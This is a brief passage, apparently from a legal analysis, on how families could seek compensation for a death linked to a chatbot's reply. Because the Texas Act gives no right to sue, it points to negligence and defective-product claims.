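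That answer works only if families can get compensation some other way. The Texas Act gives them no right to sue, so a family there would have to rely on the ordinary law of negligence and defective products. They could argue that a safer design was available, but they would still have to prove that the chatbot's reply helped cause the death.
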